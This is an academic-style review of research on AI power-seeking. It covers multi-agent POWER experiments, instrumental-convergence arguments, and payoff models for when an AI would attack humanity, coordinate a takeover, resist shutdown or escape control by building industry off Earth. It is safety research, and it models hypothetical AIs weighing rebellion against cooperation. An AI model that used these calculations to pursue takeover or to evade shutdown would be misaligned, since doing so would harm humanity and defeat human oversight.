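Most pairs of agents lie somewhere between complete opposition and a shared payoff, and Harris and Suo ran experiments on this middle ground. They avoid having to choose an equilibrium by letting the two agents learn one after the other:

1. The human learns the best policy for each of many reward functions, while the AI moves at random.
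2. Harris and Suo freeze the human's policies. The AI then learns its best response to each of them, for each of its own reward functions.
3. They put the two together and calculate what each can expect from every starting position, averaged over the pairs of reward functions.

The formula for POWER changes only in its value term. The AI's value is the most it can get with the human's policy fixed. The human's value is what that policy earns once the AI has adapted to it, which may no longer be the most the human could get. Harris and Suo have the AI adapt second because they reason that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to it to stand still. They draw the two reward functions jointly, so they can make the goals identical, unrelated or anything in between.

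The first experiment used a three-by-three grid. The two agents can stand in the same cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint positions, each with its own random reward for each agent. When the agents have identical goals, they have the same POWER in every joint position. The human then benefits more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER is 0.921 when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner, and 0.914 when they swap places.

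If the two agents' goals are unrelated, the human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. Across the 81 positions, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's is about −0.5, so positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default. It occurs even though neither agent wants to harm the other or can block the other's way.

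A smaller example helps explain the result. Suppose the human and the AI each make one move. For each combination of moves, a coin toss decides whether the human gets 1 or 0, and a separate toss does the same for the AI. If the human has two moves to choose from and the AI has only one, the human picks the better of two outcomes and expects 0.75. If the AI also has two, the human has less control over the result and can only pick the move that is better on average over what the AI might do, which lowers the human's expectation to 0.69. The AI can predict the human's move, so having a second option raises its own expectation from 0.5 to 0.75.

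This happens only because each agent's reward depends on where the other agent is. If each reward depended only on the agent's own cell, neither agent would affect the other on this grid and the correlation would be zero. The experiment therefore models agents with different plans for the same surroundings, such as two builders who want different houses on one plot. Its results are less informative about agents that could ignore each other.

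Harris and Suo tested how similar the goals must be to remove the clash by giving the agents identical rewards in some draws and unrelated rewards in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. That figure depends on this way of mixing goals. Even a high correlation between goals might not be safe, because the two sets of goals could agree about almost everything while the AI's favourite outcomes are among the human's worst, and a capable AI would aim for its favourites. A positive correlation in POWER can also hide particular conflicts. Two friends building together in the video game Minecraft each benefit from most of what the other does, but they cannot both mine the same block of gold.

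### The maze and the blocked corridor

Harris and Suo then moved the agents, still with unrelated goals, to a maze of 31 cells. They also tried a version in which the agents cannot occupy the same cell, so that one can stand in the other's way. This changed the correlation in opposite directions, depending on how far ahead the agents looked:

| | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell banned |
|---|---|---|
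| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban gives short-sighted agents a reason to keep their distance, because a neighbour blocks one of the few moves they care about. In one comparison without the ban, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI stands beside it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction further away. With the ban, these figures are 0.640 and 0.651, so the human has more POWER when the AI is further away. Because being close together is now bad for both agents, their interests overlap a little more than they do without the ban.

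The far-sighted AI can also use the ban to trap the human in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right by standing in the way. The AI's POWER is highest where it can do this, and the human's POWER is much lower in the cells where it could be trapped. As Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.1, a reward five steps away counts for only a hundred-thousandth of its value, so a short-sighted AI has almost nothing to gain from a trap that takes several steps to set.

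### How far this applies to equals

The main limitation of these experiments is that the human never adapts. The human learned its policies with an AI that moved at random, and keeps using them after the AI has learned to exploit them. A human who could learn might stay out of the corridor or block the AI first. The experiments are therefore closer to a singleton facing a weaker party than to a multipolar world. The set-up cannot represent even a chess game between well-matched players, because it would turn the game into one between a person and a superintelligence.

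In most of the experiments, the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. This may be a result of its dominance. The coin-toss example can be changed so that neither agent is able to predict the other:

| Moves open to the human | Moves open to the AI | Human expects | AI expects if it can predict the human | AI expects if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
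| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An AI that can predict the human gains nothing by taking away one of the human's two moves, while an AI that cannot predict the human raises its expectation from 0.69 to 0.75. In this example, then, equals have a reason to limit each other that the dominant AI lacks. The corridor example shows that a dominant AI can have such reasons too once it plans several steps ahead. The two-move example also leaves out retaliation, which could easily outweigh an equal's gain.

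More recent work has not settled what happens between equals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a robot that tries to increase people's power, but it works out how each human will behave before choosing its own policy, partly to avoid multiple equilibria. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much one agent's action makes other agents' decisions more certain. This captures influence on other agents directly, but it differs from POWER, since an agent could greatly influence others and still be unable to achieve most goals.

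### Limiting a partner's power

Agents with identical goals can still have reason to limit each other's power. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) study teams in which a partner might break down, come under an attacker's control or acquire different incentives. They measure the power of agent j over agent i as the amount i would lose if j acted as harmfully as possible for one step, whereas POWER measures what an agent could gain.

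In Li and Dennis's simplest game, two players get 3 each if both choose X, but a player who chooses X gets nothing if the other chooses Z. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does. The other player therefore has a power of 3 over a player who chooses X and none over one who chooses Y. Li and Dennis subtract λ times this power from each player's reward, where λ sets how much the power matters. If both choose X, each then gets 3 − 3λ, while Y still gives 2, so Y is better when λ is above one third.

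Li and Dennis prove that an agent with this penalty ranks its policies exactly as an agent that cares only about reward would in a modified game. In the modified game, with probability λ, an adversary controls one of the agent's partners for a single step. In the simple game, a player who expects betrayal with probability λ also values X at 3 − 3λ. Limiting a partner's power is therefore an instrumental goal for any agent that thinks its partner might turn on it, even if the agent doesn't dislike the partner's power for its own sake. Li and Dennis also use the equivalence to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in which all the agents balance reward against power in this way.

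One test of the idea used a kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a nearby pot, and each has a private pot further away. They make the most soups, nine, when one uses the shared pot and the other uses a private pot. But the cook using the private pot could ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding a single wrong ingredient, which nobody can remove. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can spoil the other's work.

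Cooks trained only on the task earned a reward of about 105, and their partners' power over them was 217 for one cook and 204 for the other. When Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 and applied the penalty at every step, the reward fell by about a tenth, to about 94, and the power figures fell to 86 and 77. The cooks gave up that reward to depend less on each other. They could not lock a partner out of the kitchen, so they could protect themselves only by working apart.

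Li and Dennis also tried a second method, in which the cooks learn from occasional sabotage during training. In the ordinary kitchen, it worked about as well as the first method for one cook and somewhat worse for the other. They then replaced the ingredients with chemicals that explode if mixed, set the penalty for an explosion at 100,000, and set λ to 0.0001. Sabotage was so rare in training that the second method did not reliably teach the cooks to avoid the danger, and one cook's partner still had an average power of nearly 300,000 over it. With the first method's explicit penalty, the average was below 140 for both cooks.

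## Is power-seeking easier to predict when total control is within reach?

POWER measures how useful a position would be to an agent, averaged over the goals the agent might have. It leaves out what the agent would have to spend or risk to get there. Some philosophers think most arguments that AIs will seek power also leave this out. The omission may matter less for an AI that could take control of nearly everything.

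### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, agrees that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and he might fail.

Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that AIs will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail and partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them.

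One reply is that acquiring power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for people. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the AI's goals. He is only partly right, because greater ability can shorten an attempt and make it less likely to fail, whatever the agent wants. Gallow himself would presumably accept a billion dollars if getting it took him five minutes. But greater ability does not remove an objection to the act itself, such as Thorstad's objection to robbery.

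Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, has also come to stress how easy a takeover would be. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that the classic analyses rely heavily on AIs that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's trade-offs become much more complex. A commenter on the essay objected that the classic argument proves too much, since people don't fully share each other's values either, and violent takeover attempts are far rarer than it would predict. The reply was that this disputes only the assumption of an easy takeover. That seems correct, but it also means that the classic argument tells us little about an AI that could not win easily. (Human history doesn't settle the matter, because people are restrained by their scruples as well as by their rivals.)

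### What random goals predict

Gallow asks what we should expect a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, to pursue when we know nothing about its goals. He assigns each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies Sia. He draws the numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Sia then takes the action with the highest expected value. An action counts as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than if every available action were equally likely.

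If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, the odds are always even. With more actions or several steps, Gallow finds three biases.

The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected value averages over them, so that value is less likely to be extremely high or low. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two further outcomes. If the values of the outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, Sia picks the certain action 36.6% of the time and each of the others 31.7%.

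Sia also favours actions that allow more choices later. If a different prize is offered on each of five days and taking one ends the game, Sia has a four in five chance of waiting on the first day, because that is the chance that the best prize comes later.

Sia's third bias is towards keeping its goals. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them and then certainly choose *a*. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its goals, so it keeps them two times in three, even though it may care about the change itself.

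Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He illustrates this with Russian roulette. If Sia takes the safe option, the game ends, but if it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans therefore begin with a round of roulette, which makes Sia more likely to play than to take the safe option.

He also doubts that the biases favour eliminating humanity. The result would depend on how people responded, so such a plan might leave a great deal to chance. Rivals as capable as Sia would presumably be even harder to predict, which would be a slight further reason against the attempt.

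In an online discussion of a draft, a reader objected that none of the models included actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every model rather than a particular one. But his results depend on Sia valuing each world independently, and agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. Suppose a robot can walk to one of three neighbouring fields, or build a cart and drive to one of three distant regions. If all six values are independent, it builds the cart half the time. If the neighbouring fields are so alike that the robot values them equally, walking in effect offers only one outcome, and it builds the cart three-quarters of the time. Gallow's set-up may therefore understate how attractive technology and resources would be.

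### Thorstad's objections to the power theorems

Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions favour keeping options open, and so favour staying switched on. Thorstad objects that an AI can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. Power in the theorem's sense is just being well placed to achieve goals, and an agent might use it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues present the further step, to accumulating resources at the expense of others, as a conjecture, so the objection is as much to how others use the theorems as to the theorems themselves.

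Another objection concerns how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave. In the earlier example of a robot that could switch itself off or enter a hall with three rooms, 18 of the 24 ways to assign rewards favoured the hall. If nine Dreamland states replace the off state, three quarters of the assignments favour Dreamland instead.

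The obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but if it is right, we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states. A defender of the counting argument could add that an agent with goals for the outside world gains nothing from having more ways to dream. This is a good answer, but it relies on an assumption about the AI's goals, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

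In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also questions whether we can learn anything about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging those values would make him prefer one of the crimes, but that does not mean he could easily have become a criminal. He thinks the same may be true of an AI that learned its values through reasonably good training. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that most settings of the reward in training would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved, and that designers do not choose settings at random.

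To support the claim that AIs can understand such limits, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is better evidence of how a model answers questions than of how an agent would act with a great deal to gain.

Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power-seeking need not be very likely to be worrying. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to cause concern. Thorstad could fairly answer that the theorems do not establish that figure either.

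He also complains of what he calls the wise fool problem. The theorems are about AIs wise enough to overpower humanity, but they represent these AIs with simple models from reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects rewards from states. Tarsney uses a more general model, although he still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

### Tarsney's definitions of power

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree, where some forks are choices and others are chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent's power at any point depends on which lotteries it can still choose.

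Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random, under three conditions:

- No outcome has an advantage, so any swap of utilities between outcomes is equally likely.
- No assignment of utilities is ruled out.
- The agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all the outcomes.

Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the utilities are independent. He calls a ranking of options weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition must be satisfied for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

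He then tries four definitions of power:

| Definition | Option A is more powerful than option B if | A random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | more often than B |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and every small variation on it | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after swapping the names of some outcomes | at least as often as B |
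| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after swapping the names of some outcomes | more often than B |

These results support some of the older claims. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information also never removes a lottery from the agent's options. Tarsney adds that if an option is more powerful by interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept a small enough risk of disaster to get it.

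### Offers with no ranking

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose the chess robot can join a club in Amsterdam, Berlin, Cairo or Delhi. One sponsor lets it choose between Amsterdam and Berlin, and another lets it choose between Cairo and Delhi. Neither offer includes the other, and they give the robot equal power, because swapping the names of the cities turns one offer into the other. A randomly chosen robot is equally likely to take either. An observer who knows only that the robot wants power can't predict which offer it will take, but could if they knew it wanted to play in Berlin.

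For some pairs of offers, even "equally powerful" is wrong. The following example is Tarsney's proof with four outcomes. The first sponsor now lets the robot strike out one city and picks at random from the other three. The second lets it name a favourite, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6. If a city the robot likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, its expected utilities are:

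| The robot's goal | Strike out one city | Name a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| It likes every city but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| It likes only one city | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it mostly wants to avoid the worst outcome, and hard to please if it mostly wants the best one. His three conditions allow one distribution in which almost every agent is easy to please and another in which almost every agent is hard to please. Whichever offer a ranking puts first, nearly all the agents in one of these distributions will choose the other offer. Ranking the offers as tied fails too, because a tie would require even odds of an agent choosing either one. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of options can be convergent, even weakly.

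Giving each option a score does not solve the problem. Tarsney considers one natural score, which is the highest probability an option lets the agent give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. The two sponsors' offers get the same score, although nearly every easily pleased robot would choose the first offer.

### When control is nearly total

Now suppose the second sponsor offers more control. The robot names a city and gets its choice with a certain probability. Otherwise, the sponsor picks at random from all four. (The offer above is the case where this probability is one third.) If the robot's utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results are:

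| Chance that the robot gets its choice | Robots that prefer this to striking out one city |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 75% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 100% |

At 100%, the second offer includes every lottery the first one does, so the two are no longer difficult to rank. Tarsney calls this position absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No other position can have higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. He concedes that absolute power is probably unattainable, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

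He allows exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, and for cases where seeking it has serious drawbacks. A robot that dislikes only one city fits the first exception. It expects 1 from striking that city out and 0.975 from the second sponsor's 90% offer, so it still chooses to strike the city out. But it would lose only 0.025 by switching, so a small inducement would change its choice.

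An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, and Tarsney accepts that absolute convergence would then fail. But he thinks that if we know nothing about the agent, we should treat an intrinsic liking for power-seeking as equally likely, so random agents might still choose power more often than not. This reply is weaker for AIs trained to avoid seeking power.

A related difficulty is that an agent may care how an outcome comes about. Gallow thinks real agents can have such preferences and includes them in his model. If one possible outcome is "a quiet life in which I never sought power", an agent that takes over the world can never reach it. Tarsney grants that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes this finely. His argument therefore works best for agents that care about results, such as how many paperclips exist, and much less well for agents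 that care about their own conduct.

### What rivals change

Tarsney briefly applies the argument to multipolar worlds. If future AIs live in a complex multipolar world much like today's human world, even the most powerful of them cannot hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power usually carries great risks and closes off other desirable options. In that case, he writes, knowing that power is a convergent instrumental goal may help us relatively little in predicting what these AIs will do.

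He does not prove that rivals leave more options unranked, but there is good reason to infer it. An agent without rivals can usually do anything with a large stock of resources that it could do with a small one, because it can leave the rest unused. The large stock is therefore more powerful by inclusion. If rivals might attack an agent with a large stock, the agent may no longer be able to choose the lottery in which everyone leaves it alone. Each stock then offers an option that the other does not, so neither is more powerful by inclusion. To predict which stock the agent will prefer, an observer needs to know whether the agent's final goal depends more on resources or on peace.

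However, having many agents does not always restrict what each can achieve. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Tarsney thinks one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions to future work. So AIs with compatible goals could each come close to absolute power over the outcomes they care about.

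A multipolar world may also offer an uncertain chance of total control. Suppose the robot can gamble instead of striking out one city. If it wins, it can go wherever it likes, and if it loses, its owner scraps it, which is worth 0. A robot that likes only one city takes the gamble if its chance of winning is better than one in three. A robot that dislikes only one city refuses any gamble it could lose. At even odds, only the first robot gambles, so the inference holds for a single agent, whose final goal determines whether it gambles. Tarsney considers the general version of this calculation the most interesting one still to be done, and says the challenge is to find well-motivated assumptions about the AI's likely goals and the risks it would face.

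A multipolar world can make it harder to predict what a particular AI will do while making it more likely that some AI will try to take control. Suppose each of twenty AIs has a one in ten chance of having goals that would make it attempt a takeover. If their goals are independent, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is 88%. If all twenty are copies with the same goals, the chance is only 10%.

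## When does an AI gain more from cooperating than from seizing power?

Whether the robot choosing a city should gamble on total freedom depends on how much it can get without gambling. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) applies similar reasoning to an AI deciding whether to attack humanity. The decision depends on how much the AI values cooperation (C), successful aggression (S) and failed aggression (F).

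Shulman argues that the drives on Omohundro's list are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. An attack is then less likely to succeed, which also gives the AI less reason to attempt one.

### The break-even chance of success

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the AI expects pS + (1 − p)F from attacking. It does better to attack only if this is more than C, which means that

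p > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose an AI values a successful seizure of power at 1 and a failed one at 0, and cooperating would give it a tenth of the world's resources. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible values that tenth at 0.1, so it attacks if its chance of success is above 10%. An AI with an easily satisfied goal might value the same tenth at 0.9, so it attacks only if its chance is above 90%. With a 50% chance of success, the first AI attacks and the second cooperates, although both could use more resources.

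Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based mostly on joint work with Shulman, gives a more extreme example, in which an AI wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If the maximum would fill the universe, the AI values the 10% chance a hundred billion times as much as the guaranteed trillionth.

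Salamon suspects that most AI designs would value extra resources less and less as they acquired more. This might be true even of an AI that wants far more copies of something than the universe can hold, so such an AI might also be cautious, though this is quite speculative. It might focus entirely on the tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more room, and it wouldn't need the whole universe to run the experiments.

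*Can the AI be satisfied* raises an objection to relying on easily satisfied goals. A person's need for oxygen has a limit, but their wish to improve the world may not, so the two together may have no limit. The paper applies the same point to an AI with many preferences, only some of which can be satisfied.

The objection is right about an AI that can take over without risk, but it is weaker when an attack might fail. Suppose an AI gets 0.9 from a wish that people have already satisfied, plus 0.1 times its share of the world's resources. With a one percent share, it has 0.901. If a successful attack would give it 1 and a failed one 0, it needs about a 90% chance of success to gain from attacking. If the weights are reversed, it has only 0.109, and an 11% chance is enough. The chance it needs therefore depends on how much it cares about preferences that nobody can fully satisfy, such as its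 preference for more resources.

Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands for resources are easy to meet, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gains from cooperation and from successful aggression. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly proposes satisfying easily met preferences that developers didn't intend. The most likely example it gives is a desire for reward. Developers would satisfy such a preference unless they had caught the AI behaving dangerously, or doing so would make the AI much less useful or risk making it more ambitious.

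All of this assumes that people keep their side of the bargain. If they keep it with probability q, and otherwise the AI ends up no better off than after a failed attack, the break-even chance falls to

q × (C − F)/(S − F).

If a promise is only 50% reliable, the break-even chance of winning for the AI that values cooperation at 0.9 falls from 90% to 45%. An AI that would be completely satisfied by cooperation attacks whenever it is more likely to win than people are to keep their word. In Salamon's example, an AI has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over, so people would need to be more than 80% reliable to keep it cooperating. She notes that people might break the promise deliberately or because their society is unstable, and that an AI can put more trust in small promises that people can keep quickly.

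### Equal rivals

The same comparison applies among AIs. Suppose N equally strong AIs each value resources in proportion to their amount. If they fight until one has everything, each has a 1/N chance of winning. The fight destroys a share c of the resources, so each AI expects (1 − c)/N. A peaceful division gives each 1/N.

Peace is therefore better for all of the AIs if the deal holds and fighting would destroy anything. With five AIs and a war that destroys 30% of the resources, each AI gets 0.20 of the resources from peace and expects 0.14 from war. Each has a 20% chance of winning and would need a 29% chance to prefer war, even though none of them is cautious or easily satisfied.

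Three changes to the example reverse the result:

| Situation | Value of an equal division | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| All five AIs are equally strong | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| One AI has a 40% chance of winning | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| One AI's project is worth 1, but needs over half of all resources | 0 | 0.20 |
| One AI can break the truce by surprise and win half the time | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The values are for the AI that differs from the rest. A leader would reject an equal division, but an unequal one might still work. The AI with a 40% chance of winning would do better to accept 0.30 than to fight for an expected 0.28. The other four would get 0.175 each, which is also more than the 0.105 they expect from war. Such a deal is possible because war would destroy part of what the AIs are dividing. If the leader is almost certain to win and the war would destroy almost nothing, the others have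 nothing to offer that it couldn't take.

An AI that needs over half of everything has a taste for risk, because any equal share is useless to it. The five could avoid a war by drawing lots for all the resources, but then the losers would have to hand over their shares. That brings back the problem of enforcement. If every AI can gain by breaking the truce and nobody can punish it, all five may end up fighting for an expected 0.14. (An AI that merely fears a surprise attack may also strike early, which the next section takes up.)

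### Carlsmith on the incentives

The letters C, S and F each combine several considerations, which Carlsmith separates in an essay from a series on solving the alignment problem. He starts by saying that the question arises only if an AI makes plans and follows them, considers plans that involve seizing power, and cares about results far enough ahead to get that power and use it. An AI with ten minutes left to finish a coding task could benefit from more computers, but it might not have time to break into any.

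An AI that meets these conditions compares its best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in ways its designers did not intend, with its best alternative. The result depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and on four attitudes:

- Satisfaction: how good the best alternative is for the AI.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
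- Failure aversion: how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. If she succeeds, she has to live abroad under a false name. Suppose keeping her job is worth 0 to her, life on the run with the money is worth 10, and getting caught is worth −6. The theft has an expected value of 2, so she will steal unless her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts more than 2.

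Carlsmith puts so much weight on how easy a takeover would be because these attitudes restrain an AI less when takeover is easy. Failure aversion hardly matters to an AI that is almost certain to win, and an AI with many ways to take over can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative is then enough for it to attempt a takeover. When rivals make failure likely and block some routes to takeover, any one of satisfaction, inhibition and failure aversion can be enough to stop it.

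However, Carlsmith warns that having several AIs doesn't guarantee this. If a group of AIs can easily coordinate a takeover, each member can ignore the risk of failure much as a singleton would. The same applies if each AI could easily escape human control by itself. He expects somewhat weaker AIs to exist before the first superintelligence, and thinks their work on security could help prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage. But people would then depend on those weaker AIs, and might be vulnerable if they also turned against humans.

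He thinks people should work on both the AI's motives and its options, just as they teach their children that crime is wrong and also make crime difficult. An AI with some inhibition against seizing power and a poor chance of success might be safe, even if neither would be enough alone.

### Would property and contracts help?

Giving AIs something to lose is one way to make cooperation more valuable to them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their argument concerns AIs of very roughly human ability, which could threaten humanity but could not be sure of defeating it.

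Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as another. At present, a company that owns an AI with the wrong goals has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the law supports the company. The AI therefore has reason to disempower humans first. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is the chess robots' original prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack.

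Threatening to punish the AI doesn't change this, because it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be shut down gives the AI something to lose, but Salib and Goldstein find this solution fragile. Suppose humans keep making the AI work for them but treat it better, which transfers an amount x from them to the AI. The AI obeys only if x is more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. Humans prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if 5,000 − x is more than 3,000, so any x between 1,000 and 2,000 works. But if humans get only 3,999 instead of 5,000 from a lone attack, x would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible.

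Humans also give something up for as long as they respect such a right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting it. A contract not to attack would be no more reliable, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

Courts can enforce smaller agreements, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue for damage, because otherwise the other party could pressure it into a deal by threatening to destroy it.

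Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to both sides. That is tiny next to 5,000, but the two sides can keep trading, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. (Repeated dealing can also restrain agents through their reputations, which a later section covers.)

The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. The discount per trade has to be below 0.06% for the total to pass 5,000. This may not be a serious problem if AIs and humans make billions of trades a year, but it would be for an impatient AI that trades rarely.

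A more serious problem is that the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 while trade makes the world richer. An attacker could presumably seize much of the new wealth too. Trade then prevents an attack only if, as wealth grows, the victim's future work remains worth more than everything the attacker could take.

Mutual attack also remains a Nash equilibrium with trade, since a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. The game now resembles the one between the chess robots with booby traps. If the future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each needs to believe that the other is more than 50% likely to keep trading. If it is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 17%. The two sides therefore still need some trust, but they need less of it when trade is more valuable.

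Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But people usually keep needing one another's work, so this evidence may not apply to an AI that stops needing human work.

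### What could humans offer?

If AIs did every job better than humans, they might have no reason to trade with us. They could still buy land or materials, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would keep the peace only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on human work being worth something to the AIs.

Their main reply relies on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than others would. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she would give up $500 in earnings by doing her taxes, so she hires the accountant.

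An AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. Whether this makes sense depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, hiring humans frees chips for finding primes, and humans don't need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, humans use up energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have strong reasons to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

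Comparative advantage therefore shows that trade with a much more capable AI can be worthwhile, but not that the AI would gain more from trade than from seizing the resources humans use. The lawyer can't take the accountant's house and turn it into a law office. The argument is more convincing when an AI that tried to seize those resources might lose, or would destroy much of what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would ruin resources valuable to AIs if they took over. This would lower S, but the system could also go off by mistake.

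AIs of comparable strength might have more to offer one another than humans have to offer them, especially if the AIs had different skills or controlled different resources. Two AIs with the same skills and resources could have much less to trade.

### Leaving Earth instead of fighting over it

An AI may also be able to get what it wants away from Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that many predictions of conflict assume that Earth is the only place worth controlling. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and there is far more energy and material beyond Earth than on it. An AI could therefore escape human control by building its own industry in space.

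Potapov expects this to happen in stages, over decades or centuries. He uses Mars as his example because it has carbon dioxide, water ice, rock and probably many of the metals that industry needs. At first, the machines there would need precision parts from Earth. They would gradually make more of these parts themselves, until the AI no longer needed human factories.

Potapov relates this to a model by Saklakov in which an AI runs some risk of shutdown at every step, and can remove the risk through a confrontation that would itself do the AI some harm. Moving its computers and factories off Earth would lower the risk of shutdown without a fight. Meanwhile, a confrontation would become more harmful to the AI, because it could cut the AI off from parts it still needed. In Saklakov's simple model, a far-sighted AI has more reason than a short-sighted one to remove the threat of shutdown by force.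 Potapov replies that a far-sighted AI would also have more reason to cooperate while it builds its base, if cooperating is the faster way to become independent.

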